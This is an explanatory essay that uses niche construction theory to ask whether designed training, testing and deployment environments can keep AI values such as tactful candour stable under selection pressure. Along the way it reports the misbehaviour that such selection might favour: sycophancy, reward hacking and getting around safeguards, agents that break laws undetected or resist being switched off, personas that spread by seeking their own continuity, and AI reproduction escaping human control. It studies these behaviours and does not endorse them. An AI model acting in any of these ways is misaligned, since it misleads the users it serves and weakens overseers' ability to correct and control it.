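# Can designed training and deployment environments keep nuanced AI values stable under selection pressure?

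## What does niche construction have to do with AI values?

Niche construction occurs when organisms change their surroundings in ways that alter the selection acting on themselves or on others. Birds build nests, trees shade the ground beneath them, and bacteria fix nitrogen in the soil. Later organisms live and breed in a constructed niche, under conditions that earlier organisms helped to make.

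Developers train AI systems to behave in certain ways, but competition for users, money and good test scores then acts on those systems and their successors. Can developers and public institutions create conditions of training, testing, monitoring and deployment that preserve values this competition would otherwise erode? No established literature treats this as a problem of niche construction. A few papers from 2026 apply the term to AI, mainly to describe how AI systems change the world around them. The idea that people could construct a niche for an AI system's values is an inference from the biology, which therefore needs explaining first.

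### Earthworms and their soil

Earthworms descend from aquatic animals, and their bodies are still suited to water. *Niche Construction* (Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman, 2003) uses them as a leading example, one that Charles Darwin described in 1881. The worms burrow, drag leaves underground, mix them with mineral soil and leave casts that hold more organic carbon and nitrogen than the surrounding soil. In temperate grassland they can consume up to 90 tons of soil per hectare in a year. The ground drains better and holds more air, plants grow better in it, and the extra plant litter probably feeds the worms. Most worms alive today hatched into soil that many generations of their ancestors had worked, and that soil affects which of them do well. Their offspring inherit both the soil and the genes of the worms that did well.

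The earthworm's kidneys are the part of this example most relevant to AI values. An animal that moves from water to land would normally come under selection pressure to conserve water, but earthworms have kept their freshwater kidneys and still produce the large volumes of urine typical of freshwater animals. The old trait has survived because earthworms tunnel, exude mucus and pull leaf litter below ground, which maintains surroundings where those kidneys still work. If biology offers a model for keeping an AI value stable under selection pressure, it is something like maintaining an environment where the value still works.

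The geneticist Richard Lewontin supplied the general argument in the 1980s. Biologists, he thought, pictured the environment as a set of problems and the organism as a set of solutions. He wrote that picture as a pair of equations, with O for the organism and E for the environment:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

Change in the organism depends on both the organism and its environment, while the environment changes only through its own weather, geology and so on. Lewontin's correction consists of one extra letter in the second line:

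dE/dt = g(O, E)

The histories of organism and environment depend on each other, so neither can be worked out alone. Richard Lewontin wrote, "Organisms do not adapt to their environments; they construct them," a line that John Odling-Smee and colleagues quote. Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" in 1988. His 2003 book with colleagues developed the idea into a theory and made the strong claim that niche construction is a second major participant in evolution, after natural selection.

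Many biologists do not accept that claim. One advocate and four sceptics wrote *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) together. The sceptics compare a change that organisms make to a change in the climate. It alters what selection favours, and selection then causes the evolution. This disagreement matters very little for AI, because a developer who wants to keep a value stable needs only what both sides accept, which is that organisms change their surroundings and that selection changes as a result.

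*An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) sets out a test that is more useful here. An organism must significantly modify its environment, and the modification must influence selection on some recipient, which may be a different species. For niche construction to have affected evolution, the recipient population must also respond. For AI, the first condition is easy to meet, because any company that writes a new safety test has changed the environment. The last is hard to demonstrate, and harder than in most of the biology, because when the aim is to keep a value in place, the expected response is no change. Only a comparison with similar systems that lacked the special environment could show that the environment kept the value in place.

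### What gets passed on, and what has to be redone

Biologists use the term "ecological inheritance" for altered surroundings that reach later generations together with the selection they exert. Odling-Smee and colleagues liken it to inheriting territory or property. Unlike genes, altered surroundings only have to last, not be copied, and they can come from any neighbour, related or not, at any time of life. A beaver dam often outlasts the beavers that built it, and while it stands it changes the selection on traits unrelated to building, such as vulnerability to disease. A spider's web may not last the day, and each spider spins a new one because it has inherited the genes for spinning. Many legacies fall between these cases. In a simulation from *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023), the constructed part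 of a niche lost half its value each generation unless the population renewed it.

Many parts of AI development could count as ecological inheritance. Developers run test suites written for one model on its successors. Guidelines for human raters, stored ratings, monitoring software and legal rules also persist and keep favouring some behaviours over others. These parallels are inferences, but Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, discusses one case as niche construction. Text that language models write enters the collections on which later models train, so the models partly build the world that their successors learn from.

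Organisms can start a change in their environment or cancel one, which the literature calls "inceptive" and "counteractive" niche construction. Wasps do both. The evolution of better nest paper in one group of wasps was inceptive, and according to *Niche construction in ecology* it apparently had massive effects on their range, colony size and social life. Wasps also carry droplets of water to an overheated nest, which a University of St Andrews guide classes as counteractive and describes as conservative or stabilising. Counteractive construction matters here because, as Laland and Brown (2006) argue in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, animals that damp swings in their surroundings can keep selection pressures as they were, so existing behaviour stays adaptive.

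A developer who introduces a reward for polite answers starts a change, and if the reward begins to favour flattery, adding a test to catch it counteracts that change. Keeping a value mostly means counteracting changes. This work can be continuous, as it is for the wasps, which have to keep adding water because it evaporates.

### A candid assistant

Suppose someone plans to leave her job and put her savings into a bakery, and she asks an AI assistant what it thinks of the plan. The rent alone exceeds the income she projects for the first year. A good assistant points this out early and plainly, and shows the arithmetic. It is also tactful, acknowledging the sound parts of the plan without talking down to her. And it respects that the decision is hers, so if she still wants to go ahead, it helps her look for cheaper premises.

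This is a nuanced value, meaning a disposition that depends on context, balances several aims and is hard to score with a simple test. The right answer would be different if she had already signed the lease or had asked only for a spelling check. Candour, tact and respect for her choice sometimes conflict. No obvious number measures how good the answer is, because a reader would need to know the plan, the person and the facts to judge it.

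Some simpler dispositions are close to tactful candour. An assistant can praise the bakery and ignore the rent. This is flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy. It can always decline to comment on anyone's finances and recommend an accountant. Or it can say bluntly that the bakery will fail, and repeat this when she asks for help with the lease. These are all easier to produce than tactful candour because one rule covers every case. A crude measure also rewards each one: flattery gets approving clicks, blanket refusal keeps down the count of harmful answers, and bluntness does well on a test that checks only whether the assistant stated the unwelcome fact.

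A "value" here means a tendency that shows in behaviour. Selection can act on such a tendency whether or not the model has intentions, just as it acts on a worm's kidney, which has none. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models have no goals, intentions or values at all, and that alignment methods (the techniques developers use to make systems behave as people want) work by constraining the conditions under which outputs arise. Even so, its own proposal comes close to the niche view, because it warns that researchers who look for solutions only inside the machine will neglect the institutions around it.

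### Three places where selection acts

Selection pressure, for AI, means any process that makes models or behaviours with some traits more common than those without them. Researchers disagree about whether such processes count as Darwinian evolution, but they all involve variation, something that carries over, and a filter. For the candid assistant, these three elements are present in training, in the developer's choice of models and in the market.

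Training is the most familiar. In one common method, the model produces several answers to the same request, people or an automatic judge score them, and an update adjusts the model's weights (the many numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The answers vary, the weights carry over from one update to the next, and the scoring rule selects among the answers. If raters prefer warm praise of the bakery to the sum about the rent, praise becomes more common. The biological parallel is loose here. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* reserves "selective niche" for the conditions that determine the relative fitness of competing types in a population, and a single model in training is arguably more like one animal growing up than like a population evolving.

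Dalla Riva proved that a model with the best possible next-word predictions must distinguish the situations that its training text distinguishes, and can merge all others without predicting any worse. If training also favours simplicity, the distinctions that improve prediction least tend to be lost first. A model can therefore be optimal on its training text and still fail where people later draw finer distinctions than the text did. He checked the results on very small networks, trained on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and two other books, and his theory concerns how models represent the world, not how they treat people. Still, the bakery case suggests a way to extend it. If the scored examples seldom include a case where tactful candour and flattery receive different scores, training gives the model little reason to distinguish them. Dalla Riva also describes a rescue,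 roughly the closest his theory comes to a designed niche, in which later training on a second set of tasks restores distinctions that the original text supported only weakly.

Developers then choose among models, including saved versions from different points in training, variants trained on different data or with different recipes, and internal experiments. They release some, drop others, and build the next generation on the ones they keep. This produces a lineage, a series of systems that pass on traits through shared weights, data, instructions or training recipe. The filter here is a release decision, which may weigh test results, running costs, safety reviews and a rival's launch date. If a candid version scores slightly lower with trial users than a flattering one, a single decision can determine which of them later models are built on. Dalla Riva sets out conditions of heredity, variation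 and selection for this level, and his conclusions about competition between models depend on those conditions holding.

Users and markets select among finished products. People try several assistants and stay with one, firms sign contracts, and regulators keep some systems out. Successful products shape later ones because their revenue pays for a successor, records of their use become training material, and competitors copy whatever seems to sell. A product's fitness also depends on where it is used. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) defines a model's fitness as a weighted sum of capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local demands, such as where data may be stored. As an illustration, a regulated European bank might put a weight of 0.35 on trust, while a Silicon Valley start-up might put 0.45 on capability. The scheme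 is weak evidence because two of the paper's three authors work for a company and the paper leaves most of the measurement to future work. Even without it, fitness can differ between settings, since a hospital could pay for candour that would lose a companionship app customers.

Selection pressure also moves from one level to another. For example, a developer may reward candour in training, see users switch to a more flattering rival, and revise the scoring rule in response. The next model then flatters users, even though nobody decided against candour itself.

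### A pole on an open hand

An unstable region is a range of behaviour from which a population of AI systems drifts away unless something keeps pushing it back. The standard example is a pole balanced upright on an open hand. A perfectly vertical pole would stand, but gravity increases any tilt, and does so faster as the tilt grows. For a uniform pole a metre long, a small tilt doubles in a little under a fifth of a second, so the hand has to keep moving. By contrast, a marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable, because gravity pulls it back after a nudge.

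As with a pole balanced on a hand, early corrections to an assistant's values can be tiny, but late ones must be large and may fail. A developer who checks for flattery once a year might not discover it until several releases have built on it. A good score on today's test also doesn't show whether the assistant would stay candid without the testing, just as a photograph of a balanced pole doesn't show whether the hand is about to move or stop.

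The direction of a correction also matters. A candid assistant can drift towards flattery, refusal or bluntness, and pushing it away from one may push it into another. For example, penalising only flattery makes bluntness an easy way to avoid the penalty. Whether real AI systems tend to drift further from candour after a small push or return to it is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from value to value.

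### Whose niche is it?

The main weakness of the analogy is that developers build the AI's niche, whereas earthworms build their own. Lewontin's second equation, in which changes in the environment depend on the organism and the environment, would need another term for the developers. AI systems do shape their niche in part, since some of the text they produce is used in later training, but people still write the tests and approve the releases.

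*Niche construction, sources of selection and trait coevolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler, 2017) places niche construction midway between natural selection, which fluctuates with the environment, and artificial selection, in which a breeder decides which organisms reproduce. It suggests that breeding could itself count as an extreme form of niche construction, in which people build the niche that a domesticated species has to live in. This is somewhat encouraging for developers who design AI training environments, since breeders get strong and predictable results. But the paper attributes those results to the consistency of what breeders do year after year, not to their conscious aim. A developer who changes the scoring rule every six months would lack that consistency, even with excellent intentions.

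Breeders also tend to pick traits that anyone can see or weigh, such as high yields, pretty flowers and attractive plumage. Tactful candour is much harder to observe or measure. Conservation may be the better comparison. Wardens keep a heath open for a butterfly that would lose its habitat if the trees came back. They want to preserve the butterfly for the next thirty years rather than improve it, and they have to find the money to keep cutting back the trees.

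An earthworm that stopped working the soil would soon have kidney trouble, but wardens and developers don't suffer in the same way when they neglect their work. A developer who stops testing for flattery may even see usage go up.

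## Are AI values under selection at all?

An environment designed to keep AIs candid is needed only if something would otherwise make them less candid. The best-known argument that something would is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. His concern was much more serious than flattery. He argued that competition among companies and armies would favour AI agents that behave selfishly towards people, even if some developers managed to build altruistic ones.

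An agent is "selfish" in this sense if it acts in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its motives. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that needs no ill will to take over an ant and make it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks first argues that natural selection will act on AI, using three conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, so they could apply to ideas, car designs or software.

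He thinks AI development easily meets all three conditions. Armies, companies and private users want different things, which means many different systems will exist at once. Generations can resemble each other without literal copying, because developers who train a model from scratch may still reuse its predecessor's architecture, data or training environment. People also adopt and imitate some systems more than others. With web browsers, for example, users left Internet Explorer for rivals such as Chrome, and Microsoft later built its own browser on the same technology as Chrome.

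Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term on the right measures whether systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures how far successors differ from their predecessors in that trait.

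Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of assistants are candid (z = 1) and half flatter their users (z = 0). Each candid one leaves 0.9 successors on average and each flattering one leaves 1.1. The first term is then −0.05, and if successors are exact copies, the candid share falls from 50% to 45% in one generation. But if developers retrain one in eleven of the flattering successors to be candid, the second term is +0.05, which cancels the first and keeps the share at 50%, even though selection against candour is as strong as before.

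Hendrycks also argues that selection will favour selfish traits. He imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law would help and nobody would notice. He lists several traits that could help an AI system spread, including being useful, merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence. He gives sycophancy as an example of seeming useful. People reward a model for saying what they believe is right, so a model that knows more than they do can score better by repeating their mistakes.

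Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that sometimes lead animals to help one another would also make AI systems kind to people. Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer, and he expects very capable systems to gain little from human help. Animals also favour their relatives, but AI systems are more closely related to one another than to us. These arguments are mostly about systems far more capable than people, so they give less reason to expect selfishness in an assistant that still depends on its developer for computing time.

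### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think this shows very little. They use a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in a trait have small effects on fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features. Most computer viruses are a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because they reproduce but have no source of variation.

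AI development differs from the standard biological case in several ways. Developers borrow ideas from rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and they may redesign a system in one large step. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people with some foresight choose which changes to try and, above all, which systems to keep. The Price equation holds under deliberate choice just as it does in the wild. A breeder's choices affect w, and an engineer's redesign affects Δz.

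Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He starts from a minimal definition that covers dog breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only if selection is blind. Dog breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and they often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but it produces the opposite of selfishness.

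Their test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats meet it only partly, since most choose their own mates. AI systems meet it more clearly, because people decide which ones to develop and release. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that people will, at least initially, decide which lineages get computing resources.

Hendrycks anticipated some of this in an appendix, where he argues that competitive pressure often leaves the people who select AI systems with little real choice. If a company selects an AI system because it will beat a rival's, he sees no useful difference between artificial and natural selection.

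Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make a technology safer, citing aviation. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, regulators enforce it, and an accident or attack can ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. This is a good answer to the claim that competition always erodes safety, but it depends on customers, regulators or courts being able to punish failure. Plane crashes are widely reported, whereas the woman with the bakery may lose her savings and never learn that a better assistant would have warned her about the rent.

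Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would expect the systems to strive for dominance and resist being switched off, much as Hendrycks does. They call this "going feral" and can't rule out that someone will cause it by accident or set up such a contest on purpose. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed lethal AI systems while keeping full control of their reproduction, as people have bred fighting dogs.

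In 2026 the argument moved to whether this control will last. In *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Their main recommendation, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, is that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and complete. Partial control could make things worse, because the systems that evade it are the ones that keep reproducing. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the breeder scenario is simply domestication and describes the methods developers use now. The two sides agree about what would happen in each scenario and disagree mainly about how easily a breeder scenario could become an ecosystem one.

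### Selection for pleasing people

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen accepts that selection acts on AI but expects it to produce submissive systems. Natural selection has given organisms drives that help them stay alive, whereas an AI system produces answers for other people and is kept running by data centre staff. Users adopt technologies that satisfy them, so useful systems spread. Machine learning speeds this up because feedback can adjust a model long before the market would have eliminated it.

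On this view, the likelier danger is an assistant that slavishly pleases its users rather than one that dominates them. It would please even users with delusions or unhealthy emotions, who become more extreme as it agrees with them. Heylighen cites reports of psychosis and suicide among people whom chatbots had encouraged in this way.

Hendrycks and Heylighen both predict that AI systems will flatter their users, though they classify flattery differently. Hendrycks counts it as a selfish trait because it helps a system spread, while Heylighen calls it the opposite of selfishness because the system is serving its user's wishes. The label makes no difference to a developer who wants a candid assistant. Their agreement is significant because they expect the same pressure despite disagreeing about almost everything else.

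Heylighen is less convincing when he says that nothing in AI training would induce a desire for power. An agent that developers score on finished tasks may score higher by getting around a safeguard, and it can learn to do this without any desire for power. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which a learner exploits loopholes in its scoring rule.

He also thinks AI systems have "acquired preferences" that lack the persistence of biological values, because no bodily drive holds them in place. If so, an assistant has little inside it that would keep it candid once the scoring penalised candour, and its surroundings would have to keep it candid instead. This is an inference from his view, and it is a fairly strong reason to take niche construction seriously.

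### Training as selective breeding

Most large language models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces a measured error. People disagree about whether this is selection. *Optimisation*, a blog post on the difference between selection and prediction, counts gradient descent as selection and dog breeding as a mixture of the two, since breeders have aims. One commenter objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and no culling. Another answered that it can be seen as selecting among all the small changes that could be made to the model next. This dispute mostly doesn't matter for behaviour, because scoring selects among a model's answers regardless of what happens to the weights.

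AI training resembles selective breeding more than evolution in the wild, because developers choose both the environment and the reward. They decide what text the model reads, what tasks it attempts and what earns a high score. Dogs do well in human households because people bred them there. Neither dogs nor humans acquired a general aim of having as many descendants as possible. *Optimisation* notes that humans use contraceptives. A trained model may likewise acquire habits that scored well in training without acquiring the aim of scoring well. Selected habits also tend to carry over poorly to unfamiliar situations, so a model trained to be candid about bakeries might not be candid about surgery.

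A developer has two advantages over a dog breeder. First, a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear and then keep the whole animal, faults included, while gradient descent can adjust billions of weights after each batch of examples. Second, a language model has been trained on many descriptions of tact and honesty, which have no equivalent in a dog's genes, and developers can try to use further training to connect those concepts to what the model does.

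There is some evidence that developers can select for character. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes training three models to express the traits in a written "constitution" and testing which traits each model preferred to express. The average correlation between the models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after it, so three models with rather different characters came to resemble one another closely. But this test does not show whether a model will point out a problem, such as the rent, to someone who badly wants to hear that her plan is good.

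### What makes a persona spread

A language model can also play many characters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposes a "persona selection model", in which a language model learns from its training text to simulate all sorts of people and fictional figures, and the assistant is one of them. Selection can therefore favour one character over another as well as one model over another.

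Some of the selection pressure on AI values comes from stories in the training data. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories with two rival types of character, such as helpful and dismissive ones, who reacted differently to the same trigger. The assistant picked up more from the characters that resembled it. Sarcastic characters influenced it more when it was instructed to be sarcastic. This suggests that a persona could reinforce itself. For example, an assistant that has become slightly ingratiating may learn more from ingratiating characters in the next batch of training text.

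User ratings also put selection pressure on personas. Developers usually collect users' preferences from single interactions, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking AI is most appealing over this time span. The ratings fully reward a warm persona for a pleasant first conversation but don't measure how the user feels about it a month later.

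Other selection pressures are outside the developer's control. *Persona Parasitology*, another blog post, discusses "Spiral Personas", AI characters that spread between users and models, partly through text that users post online. It treats the spreading pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as a symptom. On this view, a persona could be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it does harm. The post compares four routes by which such a pattern could spread, and applies an idea from parasitology that each route favours different traits.

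| Route | What helps a persona spread | Limit on harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | Keeping that person attached and functioning | Fairly tight, since a user who breaks down may stop talking to it |
| Users who promote it online | Getting attention and new recruits | Looser, since the user only has to stay well enough to post |
| Text that enters later training data | Getting people to publish its material | Very loose, since the user's part ends with the upload |
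| Messages between AI systems | Influencing other AI systems | None from this route, since no human takes part |

The same reasoning applies to how a persona describes itself. A persona that asks users to tell the world it is conscious will leave more traces online than one that asks them to delete the conversation. *Persona Parasitology* therefore predicts that the personas that spread will converge on seeking their own continuity, arguing for AI rights and forming close pairs with users, while decorative features such as spirals will come and go.

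The post argues by analogy and presents no measurements, but it makes a testable prediction that strains should have become visibly different from one another by late 2026. It also acknowledges several weaknesses in the argument. Patterns of text can recombine far more freely than parasites, and developers replace models within months. People also control the training process, so they can filter training data or change how much a model remembers about a user. These are small acts of niche construction, although the post doesn't use the term.

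None of the four routes rewards candour directly. A long relationship comes closest, because some people stay with an adviser who tells them unwelcome things. But others leave, and the same route can also favour an assistant that simply keeps its user attached.

### What breeders can see

Much of this dispute comes from conflating whether selection exists, who controls it and which traits it favours. Hendrycks and his critics agree that selection exists, at least in Lewontin's minimal sense. Control is a matter of degree, as it is in the domestication of cats. Developers choose which models to release, but users choose among products, and some personas spread through text without anyone planning it. Boudry and Friederich are probably right that people still control most of the process. But human control doesn't settle which traits selection favours, because breeders can select for almost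 any trait, including ones they would regret.

Boudry and Friederich introduce domestication with a passage from Charles Darwin, who wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", while nature can act on every internal organ. The limit he describes for breeders also applies to AI. A rater may not know what the bakery's rent is, whereas any breeder can see that a dog has bitten someone.

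Even a rater who knows the figures sees only the answer, not the motive behind it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that identical behaviour in training can come from different motives and lead to very different results in use. Suppose one assistant mentions the rent because the scoring guide rewards awkward numbers, and another because the user needs to know. Both get full marks, but if the user's lease also lets the landlord evict her after six months and the guide doesn't cover leases, only the second assistant is likely to mention it.

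Boudry and Friederich suggest that breeders can select AI systems for docility and obedience, which would help against the domineering machines that Hendrycks fears. But this selection could also contribute to a loss of candour. An assistant bred to be docile is close to the submissive one that worries Heylighen, and it may be too docile to tell someone that her business plan doesn't add up.

Selection could change AI values slowly. Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI systems would become a little more selfish with each generation without designers noticing and selecting against it. They may be right about power-seeking. But each release could also flatter users slightly more than the last, and designers might well notice the change and count it as an improvement because users report liking the new version better.

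## How do living things keep up the niches they build?

An environment designed to keep AI systems candid would change over time, but at a different speed from the systems in it. Biologists have studied this kind of mismatch since the 1990s, using mathematical models in which organisms slowly alter the selection pressures on them. The models help explain why a constructed niche can seem useless at first, and why it can seem unnecessary for some time after its upkeep stops.

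### Two genes and a patch of soil

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1996), in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*, modelled two genes, one that affects how much an animal changes its surroundings and another that affects a trait whose success depends on those surroundings. In an article from the same year, Odling-Smee and colleagues use earthworms as an example. The first gene might influence how much soil a worm processes, and the second how much mucus it secretes. The first gene has no direct effect on the second, but over many generations it changes the soil, and this affects which version of the mucus gene does best.

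Suppose the second gene has two variants, A, which suits worked soil, and a, which suits unworked soil. The model uses R, a number between 0 and 1, for the amount of worked soil. In the simplest version, R is the average share of builders in the population over the last n generations. Each worm carries two copies of the second gene, so it can be AA, Aa or aa. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2001), in *Cultural niche construction and human evolution*, give these fitnesses for the case where nothing but the resource matters:

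AA: 1 + εR

Aa: 1 + ε√(R(1 − R))

aa: 1 + ε(1 − R)

Here ε sets how strongly the soil affects success. With ε = 0.3, a value they use in several examples, the fitnesses are as follows.

| Amount of worked soil (R) | AA | Aa | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

Selection favours a while R is below one half and A once R is above it.

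Suppose n is 25 and no worms work the soil until one generation, when they all start. (Real genes spread more gradually, but a sudden switch makes the counting easier.) After 12 generations R is 12/25, or 0.48, and selection still favours a. It switches to A in the 13th generation, when R reaches 0.52. If the worms keep working until R is 1 and then all stop, selection keeps favouring A for another 12 generations.

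Biologists call this continued change "momentum". Someone examining the worms ten generations after the work stopped would find A still doing better than a, and could easily conclude that the work had never mattered. AI developers could make the same mistake if they dropped their tests for flattery. Their next few models might stay candid because they would still be learning from ratings and examples collected under the old tests. This is an inference from the biological model, and nobody has measured how long such a delay would last.

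Because of the delay at the start, a population may lose the variant it needs before its surroundings have changed enough to favour it. In some runs of the 2001 model, A fell below one copy in ten million before selection began to favour it, and a small population might well have lost it. Odling-Smee and colleagues add that a population that has settled into a stable state may need longer, or stronger selection, to leave it. This is the "inertia" usually listed beside momentum among the theory's results.

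### How long the soil lasts

Soil also changes independently of worms. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (1999), therefore added renewal and depletion that don't depend on the organisms to the model. In West Africa, for example, yam farmers cut clearings in the rainforest. Water collected in the clearings, mosquitoes bred in it, and the resulting malaria strengthened selection for the sickle-cell gene, which protects people who carry one copy. But the amount of standing water depended on rainfall as well as on the farmers.

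When building only adds to the resource, the 2001 paper writes the rule as:

R(now) = k₁ × R(before) + k₂x + k₃

The first term is the amount that survives from the previous generation, the second is the amount builders add when a share x of the population builds, and the third is the amount that arrives whether or not anyone builds. The table below compares two sets of parameter values, the first from one of the paper's examples and the second invented to represent a more durable resource. In both, R settles at 0.2 if nobody builds and at 1 if everybody does.

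| Share surviving each generation (k₁) | Added by builders (k₂) | Arriving anyway (k₃) | Generations of full building before selection favours A | Generations without building before it favours a again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 5 | 10 |

Durable surroundings take longer to build and can then go longer without upkeep, but a lapse also takes longer to show. Not everyone has to help with upkeep. With both sets of values, R stays above one half as long as more than 37.5% of the population builds.

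A constructed niche can also spread a variant that would otherwise be harmful. Suppose that without the soil's effect, AA would have a fitness of 0.95, Aa 1 and aa 1.05. Selection would then remove A. But when R is 0.8, the soil adds 0.24 to AA, 0.12 to Aa and 0.06 to aa, which brings the totals to 1.19, 1.12 and 1.11, and A takes over. This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to preserve an AI value that has a selective disadvantage, since the surroundings only have to outweigh the disadvantage, not remove it.

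In other cases, both variants persist. Suppose the climate favours A, with fitnesses of 1.1 for AA, 1 for Aa and 0.9 for aa, but fully worked soil now lowers the fitness of AA by 0.3 and doesn't affect the others. Worms with one copy of each variant do best, so selection can't eliminate either, and A settles at a third of all copies. The 1996 paper also found that niche construction can destroy a mixture that would otherwise be stable.

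The 2001 paper was mainly about people, who learn building practices as well as inheriting genes. Learning usually spreads a practice faster than natural selection would, which shortens the delays. It can also override selection. In one example, building died out even though builders had a fitness of 1.1 against 0.9 for everyone else, because a child with one building parent took up the practice only a quarter of the time. AI companies also learn testing practices from one another and pass them from team to team, so a useful practice could disappear because too few newcomers picked it up.

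All of this is theory about idealised populations. Two variants of a gene are also a crude stand-in for a trait like candour, which comes in degrees. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* extends the approach to traits that vary by degree, with one trait producing a resource that affects another.

### When a niche reinforces itself

So far the soil has affected only the second gene. In many real cases it also helps or harms the builders.

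Suppose builders do better than non-builders when R is above 0.5 and worse when it is below, and that their numbers change slowly enough for the soil to keep up. If 40% of the population builds, R settles at 0.52, so building spreads and the soil improves further. If 35% builds, R settles at 0.48, so building declines and the soil gets worse, which makes building decline faster. Because this feedback is reinforcing, a population at exactly 37.5% is like the pole balanced on a hand, and a small push in either direction decides where it ends up.

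If builders did worse in rich soil, perhaps because it attracted moles that caught the busiest diggers, the feedback would be undermining. Building would then fall when it was above 37.5% and rise when below, like the marble in the bowl. But if the soil took long enough to respond to building, the population could overshoot that level and swing back and forth.

Reinforcing feedback strengthens whichever direction a population is already going, whether the effects are destructive or beneficial. Some pines drop needles and oils that make forest fires more likely. The fires kill competitors that can't resist them, and some pine seeds need fire to germinate, so pines benefit from repeated burning. *Evolutionary models of niche construction*, a list of models compiled by the theory's proponents, includes one in which plants improve infertile soil enough to survive where they would otherwise have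 gone extinct. Niche construction can also harm the builders. In the simulation by Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, populations sometimes made their niches uninhabitable and had to stay away until the damage faded.

An AI company could be in either kind of loop. If customers pay for candid products, the revenue can fund more testing, but a company that starts to lose customers may cut its testing budget and then lose more. A company would learn more from working out which loop it is in than from a single good test result.

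### Who gets the benefit

Building takes energy, and an animal that lets its neighbours do it saves that energy. An animal might give up 4 units of reproductive success to make an improvement worth 20. If ten unrelated animals, including the builder, share the benefit equally, each gets 2. The builder is then 2 worse off and each idle neighbour is 2 better off, so selection will favour idleness even though the group as a whole has gained 16.

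The result changes if the benefit goes mainly to the builder. A builder that kept three quarters of it would get 15, a net gain of 11. The result also changes if the neighbours are relatives, because they are likely to carry the same genes for building. Biologists count a benefit to a full sibling at half its value. If the other nine animals are all full siblings, their combined benefit of 18 counts as 9. Adding the builder's own 2 makes 11, well above the 4 it gives up by building.

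Nisioti and Moulin-Frier cite a model by David Krakauer and colleagues in which niche construction could emerge because builders were able to monopolise the niche. Scott-Phillips and colleagues describe models in which selection favours building that disadvantages the builder, because it helps distant descendants. They also mention that a building trait that is a disadvantage in itself can spread by "hitchhiking". Builders tend to end up with other traits that do well in constructed surroundings, and the building trait spreads as selection favours those traits.

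### Beavers and their dams

Beavers meet the condition fairly well. A colony is usually a breeding pair with their young from the last year or two, and it defends its stretch of water against other beavers. The pond covers the entrance to the lodge, which keeps predators out, and gives the colony somewhere to store branches for the winter. Most of the benefit therefore goes to the beavers that do the work and their close kin, though fish, frogs and ducks use the pond too.

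Beaver dams leak and floods damage them, so beavers have to keep adding mud and sticks. The sound of running water helps trigger this work. When the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson played a recording of it to captive beavers, they piled material on the loudspeaker. In the wild this response is useful, because running water near a dam usually means a leak. But the captive beavers were responding to a sign of damage rather than to damage itself, so beavers could presumably miss a silent leak.

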